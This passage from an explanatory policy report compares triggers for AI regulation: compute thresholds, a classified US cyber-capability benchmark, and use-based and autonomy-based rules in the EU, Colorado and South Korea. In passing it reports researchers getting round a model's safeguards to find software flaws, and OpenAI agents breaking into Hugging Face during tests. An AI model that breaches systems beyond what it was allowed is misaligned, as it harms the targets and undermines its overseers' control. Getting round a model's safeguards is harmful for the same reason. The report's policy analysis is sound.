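A law would have to specify who does the testing. Developers know their models best but also have the strongest interest in the result. Anthropic, itself a developer, thinks third parties should ultimately determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, while trying to spare small companies. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Most of this testing is voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company for access to its next model may hesitate to publish unfavorable results about the current one.

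The statute would also have to specify which version of a model to test. Most released models refuse dangerous requests, so testing them measures their safeguards as much as their abilities. Testing a version without refusals makes more sense for a trigger, because attackers look for ways around refusals. The European Commission similarly does not count safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

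Even a thorough test can become outdated, because later fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools can add abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. A law could require a new test after a material change, but it would then need to define "material". Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk analysis whenever the company releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. That works as an internal rule, but a court would need to know what "significantly" means.

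The margin for error can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 60 percent of a large pool of hacking problems, and testers use a random sample of 100. A model that solves 56 of them has a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 66 percent, so it could be on either side of the threshold. If developers must show that their models are below the threshold, a model is exempt only if it solves 50 or fewer. If the regulator must show that a model is above it, the law covers only models that solve 70 or more. The burden of proof therefore moves the effective threshold by 20 problems. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side takes about 2,400 problems.

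Companies have also struggled with safety margins. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its techniques couldn't confidently predict such a buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

The wording of a threshold also needs updating. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI research, because readers could take "doubling" to mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can make such changes in weeks, but if the wording were in a statute, the legislature would have to amend it or authorize an agency to revise it.

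Whether a developer learns a capability test's result early enough depends on which duties the law attaches to it. Testing unfinished versions during training gives some warning, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra before release. That is early enough to add safeguards or undergo an audit, but too late for duties that apply from the start of training.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for companies behind the frontier, shows how a developer could plan around a capability trigger. The company keeps testing its most advanced models to confirm that they stay below set scores on a general benchmark and on tests related to particular hazards. It also checks that it hasn't specially trained them on biological data. If a model fails any of these checks, stricter measures take effect. METR deliberately sets the scores low because simple benchmarks only approximate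 dangerous abilities.

Under the same template, the company uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would push its models over the scores. A developer could then find out before a run whether it was likely to be covered, and a small company far below the threshold could skip the expensive tests. The forecast would be least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in the later models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3. A developer that relied on it might not learn that the law applied until it had paid for the run.

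## Why did US federal policy move from compute to a cyber capability test?

The US government tried a compute threshold under President Biden and a capability test under President Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, fulfilling a campaign promise, and for more than 16 months federal policy had no working trigger for general-purpose models. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials designed a test for that ability.

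### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the models it was aimed at by what they could do. A "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

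- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Safeguards made no difference to the definition. A model that refused dangerous requests still counted if it had the ability.

In 2023 there was no agreed test for these abilities, so section 4.2 of the order set compute thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Those thresholds were still in force when the order was revoked.

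| What a company had | Level that triggered reporting |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ training operations |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast internal connections | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second |

A company training or planning a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. A company with a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and capacity, even if nobody had trained a large model on it. About 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would reach that level. The cluster reports gave officials a rough check on the model reports, because they would have reason to question a company that had that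 much hardware but reported no large model.

The order did not explain why its threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, but the reason is fairly clear. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are far smaller than chatbots, and a specialised design tool might help someone make a pathogen at a scale where a general model could do little. A single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them all. EvolutionaryScale reported that training ESM3, its 2024 protein model, took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the lower threshold.

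Congress had not passed an AI law, so Biden relied on existing powers. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the statute, since AI is a mostly civilian technology. The statute also limited the order, because a power to collect information supports compulsory reports but not a ban on releasing a model. A separate part of the order covered cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. *House Document 118-75*, Biden's message to Congress, tied that part to an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, so cyberattacks were already one of the reasons for counting compute.

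Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI released Grok-3 the following month, the earlier of the two models that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers may have reported training plans while the order was in force, but its main compute threshold probably never covered a publicly available model, so it is hard to judge whether the threshold worked.

The Biden administration used the same number in an export rule it issued a week before leaving office. The rule would have required a licence to send the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries, but it exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Trump administration promised a replacement without settling its form, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's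 *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### Mythos and the return of federal review

Some federal testing continued after the revocation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated models under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with CAISI. CNN's Hadas Gold reported that Mythos had pushed worries about AI and cybersecurity to a "tipping point" in April and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review.

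According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan officials considered would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. This use-based trigger would not have covered hackers, who don't buy through government contracts. Another draft asked developers to share their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies competing with China. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days but kept the classified review.

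The signed order does not mention compute or give a reason for leaving it out. Still, a compute threshold would have suited this problem badly, because officials were worried about one ability and compute predicts single abilities poorly. Also, nobody outside Anthropic could say with confidence whether Mythos had crossed 10²⁶ operations.

### What the order of June 2026 sets up

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure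 Security Agency (CISA).

The three departments build the test together, but the director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the "determination" is the setting of the threshold. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it. A developer can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether its model qualifies, but the order doesn't say which agency to contact. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets the NSA director's role as including the designation of models, which is the most natural way for the system to work.

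Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Under the order, the government's access can last up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, although several news reports count the 30 days back from public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before public release.

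The test used to select models for scrutiny also identifies models useful for defense, because a model that can find flaws for an attacker can find them for a defender too. Another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still provides the government benchmark a mandatory system would need to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that this is a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order. The comparison is fair for cyberattacks, since Biden's order described dangerous abilities but had to use compute to find the models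 that might have them. The new order has no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against outside threats. It also notes that the order provides no new money and does not define "covered frontier model".

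### A binding directive ten days later

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was sold to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of this kind of export control on an AI model.

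Officials acted because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that if models were generally recalled over narrow bypasses, new releases would halt across the industry. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight of them could write the one working exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique.

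In this case, the Commerce Department responded to a report that safeguards had failed, not to a threshold of any kind or a measurement of what the model could do beyond its rivals. The classified benchmark was not due until August. Section 3(c) did not prevent the department from acting, because it limits only what the government may do under that section, not its export powers.

Other companies learned from this. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration had approved it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes a company that declines a request. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street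 Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

Their argument is strong on the events of June but weaker on the benchmark, since the government could have used export controls on Anthropic even without the June order.

### The framework nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not publish it. Public accounts come from people who attended or heard about the meetings, so the details may be incomplete.

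By these accounts, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said the last two terms were not clearly defined. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be an unusual limit on internal use.

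A review of nearly finished models just before launch comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during its developer's own testing. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour back to early May.

The exclusion of open-weight models is odder. The government can't recall such a model once it is released, so a capability test seems most useful before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is true of a scheme based on cooperation, but it doesn't explain why the framework excludes American open models, whose developers might cooperate. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their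 models. Some observers thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by reducing the regulatory obstacles they face. Others argued that it could push customers towards closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has given little explanation. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not determine whether the White House withheld it for national security, to avoid outside advice or for some other reason.

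There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of models' training data. A realistic hacking test may also include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the NSA's choice of tasks could reveal how it attacks other countries' systems or which American defences it considers weak. The NSA's experience with such attacks and defences also makes it better placed than most to tell a serious attack from a classroom exercise. Companies will hand over unreleased models only if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

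These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, and perhaps to the passing score, but not to a general definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the length of a review. The government could publish those and still keep the questions secret, much as the EU protects trade secrets but requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

Secrecy also causes problems inside the companies. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who points out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance. The engineers who could act on a warning about a model may therefore not be allowed to see the test results.

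Pressure to publish the framework grew during the autumn. Federal agencies were sued over the undisclosed rules (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and a coalition from left and right called for their publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* for Lawfare.

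Civilian testing also became less visible. The June order calls for consulting the Commerce Department through its standards institute but gives CAISI no role by name. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect.

### A public number for a secret test

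| | Executive Order 14110 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a published number | Result on a classified cyber test |
| Dangers in view | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who can apply it | Any developer, before training | The government, once a developer asks |
| What follows | Compulsory reports | Optional access for up to 30 days |
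| Open-weight models | Covered | Left out, by reports of the framework |

The new trigger tracks cyber risk better than a compute threshold does, because it could identify a model that hacks well after a small training run. It has the usual weaknesses of capability tests, such as testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities. Secrecy makes these weaknesses harder to find, because outside researchers can't point out a flawed task or repeat a result.

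The old compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations was easier to apply than to verify, and the public saw no reports. Outsiders could still argue about the rule. Hooker could object to the number, and other researchers could estimate which models exceeded it. Nobody without access can do either for the NSA's threshold. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, the public could not tell whether Astra exceeded the threshold in the government's own test.

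A hidden threshold also makes favouritism difficult to detect. Conner gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. The example is plausible because the administration was already in court with Anthropic over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the benchmark to favour a company. If the threshold were a published amount of compute, a company treated differently from a rival could show that both were above it.

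The obligations changed along with the trigger. Biden's order required companies to report information but gave officials no access to the model. Trump's order offers them access, which is far more useful for testing, but developers can refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find a problem. Just Security, a law and policy site, suggests looking at what companies gain by joining, since firms often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. Participants can gain early contact with officials and a reputation for official approval, which smaller firms that never saw the framework can't easily get.

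Congress could keep the capability test and give it a firmer legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants frontier models overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions the public can question. The Center for American Progress would let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Neither proposal requires the government to publish the test questions. A judge could examine classified results in private, as American courts already do in some national security cases.

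## What do use-based rules catch and miss?

A program that unfairly rejects job applicants can be small and has no hacking ability, so neither a compute threshold nor a hacking test would catch it. The EU AI Act covers it through its rules for AI systems, which depend on what a system is for. Colorado and South Korea have passed laws with similar triggers.

### Why regulate the use?

Harm often depends on the setting. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German organisation that helps companies comply with the Act, notes in its 2026 study *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* that software for analysing documents might be low-risk in a marketing department and high-risk in human resources. The underlying model has the same compute and abilities in both departments, so only a rule about use can cover one without covering the other.

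Small models can also do serious harm, a point Governor Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047. Suppose a company trains a hiring model with a million parameters on 50,000 past applications of 500 tokens each, and goes through them ten times. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one A100 chip at full speed would finish in about five seconds. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is almost seven billion times higher. If employers use the model to screen two million applicants a year and it wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, 20,000 people a year lose a chance at a job.

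A use-based trigger also doesn't go out of date as training methods improve. A rule on hiring tools applies whether the developer trained the tool from scratch or distilled it from a stronger model.

### How the AI Act sorts uses

Article 5 of the Act bans nine practices outright, by the European Commission's count. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025.

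The ninth ban, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. An ordinary image generator could therefore be illegal because its filters are weak.

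"High-risk" systems are the tier below banned ones, and companies may sell them if they meet strict requirements. A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), covers AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party assessment before sale. AI that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but AI that predicts which floor people will want, to shorten the wait, normally isn't. The 2026 amendment wrote this distinction into the Act by excluding AI used only for convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

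Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, whether or not the AI is part of a regulated product. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area count. The Commission can add more by delegated act, but only inside these eight areas.

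A listed use is not high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes cases where it doesn't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four situations in which this applies: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. However, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

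Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, cited by appliedAI, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. Deployers, the companies that only use such a system, have lighter duties.

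### A hiring tool, with one fact changed

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for interview. No ban applies, and the tool isn't part of a product that Annex I covers. But Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Scoring people on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply and the tool is high-risk.

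An AI hiring tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the main test is how heavily the tool's output influences which candidates advance. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the tool ranks highest, the tool has in effect rejected 380 people. The tool is also high-risk when used to hire freelancers instead of employees, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

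If the software instead put every CV into the same layout, without scoring or sorting them, and the recruiter read all 400, it would be doing a narrow procedural task. The exemption should then apply, and the tool would no longer be high-risk, even though the supplier and customer are the same and the underlying model could be too. The supplier would still have to record its reasoning for the exemption before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database.

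Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists another hiring tool that falls outside the high-risk category, a checker that flags potentially discriminatory words in job adverts. The checker may well run on a larger model than the ranking tool, but it assesses the employer's text rather than the applicants.

The provider makes this classification itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Compliance costs give companies a reason to describe a ranking as mere preparation, and an authority may not check the description until somebody complains.

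### How hard is it to classify a system?

The appliedAI study tested this on 628 German startups. Its researchers collected public descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI, classified them with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They then classified each startup by its riskiest use.

| Result | Startups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4 percent |
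| Transparency duties only, such as telling users that they are talking to AI | 147 | 26.3 percent |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3 percent |
| Could not be classified | 69 | – |

The researchers could not classify 11 percent of the startups even after a manual review, often because they did not know where a customer would use the product. Software that predicts when a machine needs repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure, so a supplier that sells to several industries may not have a single risk class for its product. The risk class can also depend on the data used. A tool that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' traits.

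appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which used drafts of the Act, classified 40 percent of systems as unclear. The new study's lower figure doesn't prove that the law became easier to apply, because the samples and methods differ.

The institute also concludes that its 25.4 percent far exceeds the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, but its figure is a share of companies, not applications. The average startup had 3.9 uses, and one high-risk use was enough to put it in the top group. If 7 percent of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about 25 percent of startups (1 − 0.93^3.9) would have at least one. The true share of uses is likely above 7 percent, because high-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, such as makers of medical software. Still, the study doesn't show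 that the Commission was wrong, and it ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower its count.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

No company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union gave as its reasons that technical standards and official guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due in February 2026, but it published only a draft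 in May (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), and its guidance still referred to a draft in September.

The delay will have effects after 2027, because the Act covers a system on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can sell more of the same type and model. A company that launched the ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the requirements. Providers of systems meant for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For software that changes often, whether the Act applies will depend largely on how regulators interpret "significant".

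### Colorado's consequential decisions

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law similar to the EU's high-risk rules. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it would have regulated AI that was a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing, loans and medical care. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. xAI challenged the law in federal court, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before the original took effect.

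The new law's trigger is much like the old law's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes it as covering automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, which is close to the wording of the EU's exemption. The obligations changed far more. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping duties. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is also gone, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

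The supermarket's ranking tool would still be covered in Colorado. If it materially influenced a rejection, the employer would have 30 days to describe the tool's role to the applicant, according to the business news site CFO Dive. But the law would not have required anyone to test the tool for bias. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date. Enforcement may come later because, according to the legal news site LawFuel, a court stay in xAI's case extends to the new law. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to request an injunction, and the stay lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The Trump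 administration also wants federal law to override state AI laws, so the statute's future is uncertain.

### South Korea's two triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect with its implementing decree on 22 January 2026, regulates AI by both use and compute. The law firm Shin & Kim describes "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights, in specific areas such as recruitment and loan screening. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies that offer such systems need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

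A separate set of duties covers "high-performance" AI, which the science ministry defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the Korean government presented this as a world first. The Act's third set of duties, on transparency, covers generative AI.

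A system is covered if it meets either trigger. A small recruitment tool falls under the high-impact rules, and a very large chatbot falls under the safety rules. The two triggers together still miss a strong model if it was trained with less than 10²⁶ operations and nobody offers it for a high-impact use.

Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports complaints from Korean startups that the use-based wording is vague. Vague wording also troubled the reviewers of German startups, but a compute threshold at least gives a company a number to check.

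### General-purpose systems

A chatbot can rank applicants, mark exams and write poems, so a law based on purpose has to specify which purpose counts. The AI Act uses the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that these materials present as useful for almost anything is high-risk unless they consistently exclude the high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a manager using the system to sort CVs.

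This gives chatbot companies a strong reason to forbid the listed uses everywhere. If a shop manager then pastes 200 CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best ten, responsibility may shift to the shop. Article 25 of the Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of somebody else's system so that it becomes high-risk. It isn't settled whether typing a request counts as such a change, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If it does, the shop has to meet all of a provider's duties for software it can't inspect.

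The shop would need technical documents, a list of known weaknesses and some way to test the system. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply all of these, but the requirement does not apply if that provider "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot company can therefore forbid the use to keep itself out of the high-risk category and avoid having to help a customer who ignores the ban.

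That is defensible where the customer broke a clear rule, but it also means that the people most likely to misuse a chatbot for hiring will know the least about how it behaves. The duties on general-purpose models partly make up for this by requiring a model's provider to inform companies that build products on it. The amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. An employer could use such data to compare how a tool treats different groups, even without access to the model's training data.

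### Misuse and internal use

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so a chatbot doesn't become high-risk when somebody asks it for help with a cyberattack. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, and the provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when managing risks.

Annex III would not help either. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used to keep a water system safe, but not AI used to attack one. The Commission couldn't simply add hacking to the list, because it can only add uses within the eight areas, and criminals don't publish instructions for use that would identify hacking as their system's purpose. The list also doesn't cover a developer's tests of its own AI agents, such as the tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

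The new ban on intimate images shows that lawmakers can write a use-based rule that covers misuse by asking what a system foreseeably produces and whether its safeguards work. This test is easier to apply to images, which an investigator can recognise at once, than to computer code or biology advice, which may be as useful to defenders and researchers as to people who would misuse it.

### How much existing law already covers

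Defenders of use-based regulation can reply that other laws fill many of these gaps. Employers may not discriminate, whatever software they use, and hacking is a crime with or without AI. The EU has accepted part of this argument. The 2026 amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing safety law protects people equally well, allowing it to limit the Act's duties for other products, such as medical devices.

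The reply is strongest for products like these, where a manufacturer already has to prove safety before sale. It is weaker for hiring, because discrimination law depends largely on people who suspect unfair treatment and complain. The European Commission argues that existing law is insufficient for AI partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its decision. A rejected applicant may not even know that a program ranked the applications. Under Colorado's disclosure duty, the applicant would at least learn this and could then rely on ordinary discrimination law.

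Existing law helps least with the misuse of powerful general models. A court can punish someone who used a chatbot to attack a hospital's network, but only after the attack, and the verdict wouldn't require the developer to test what the chatbot can do.

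## Can a system's autonomy decide its obligations?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer was using them, so there was no intended purpose to assess under a use-based rule. The agents could take many steps in a row without a person approving each one. Some lawmakers and researchers want a system's obligations to depend on this autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent here is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as a web browser. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. Suppose a company uses the same model to manage its servers in one of three ways:

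- The model suggests commands, and an engineer types them.
- The model runs commands itself after the engineer approves each one.
- The model runs whatever commands it chooses and sends a summary every morning.

A model's training compute and test scores are the same whether an engineer types or approves each command or only reads a summary the next morning. Only an engineer who sees each command before it runs can stop one that would delete the customer database.

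The essay calls access to tools agency and treats it as separate from autonomy. A program that runs unattended all day has high autonomy, but if it can use only a calculator, it can do little harm. A law would have to account for both.

### Driving as a precedent

Driving law already uses levels of automation. SAE J3016, a widely used engineering standard, has six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives or constantly supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within a defined setting, such as certain streets in good weather, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

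Regulators impose duties when human supervision ends. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. A company that wants to test without a driver must certify that its cars meet Level 4 or 5, and must give the police a plan for dealing with the cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it so as to intervene immediately. The think tank interface describes the Act as moving liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy. The think tank wants the same for AI agents, so that responsibility shifts to developers as users lose control. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* also uses the Act as a model for a scale that would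 help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm.

The comparison works well for compensation, because a court can look back at how much control the user had. A trigger for safety duties has to work in advance, and one is much easier to design for cars. A car does one task, so a regulator can specify the roads, speeds and weather, then count crashes per mile. Anyone nearby can also see when the driver's seat is empty. An agent might edit code, book a flight and email a customer within an hour, and nobody can list beforehand every setting it will work in.

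Even in driving, the human's role can be nominal. The driver of a car with a Level 2 system is responsible for supervising it even when paying little attention, so a manufacturer can sell quite capable automation at a low legal level.

### Scales for AI agents

An older scale divides control between a person and a computer into ten levels. According to VentureBeat, at Level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at Level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action, and at Level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to.

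The Knight essay has five levels, defined by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions | Controls the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time |
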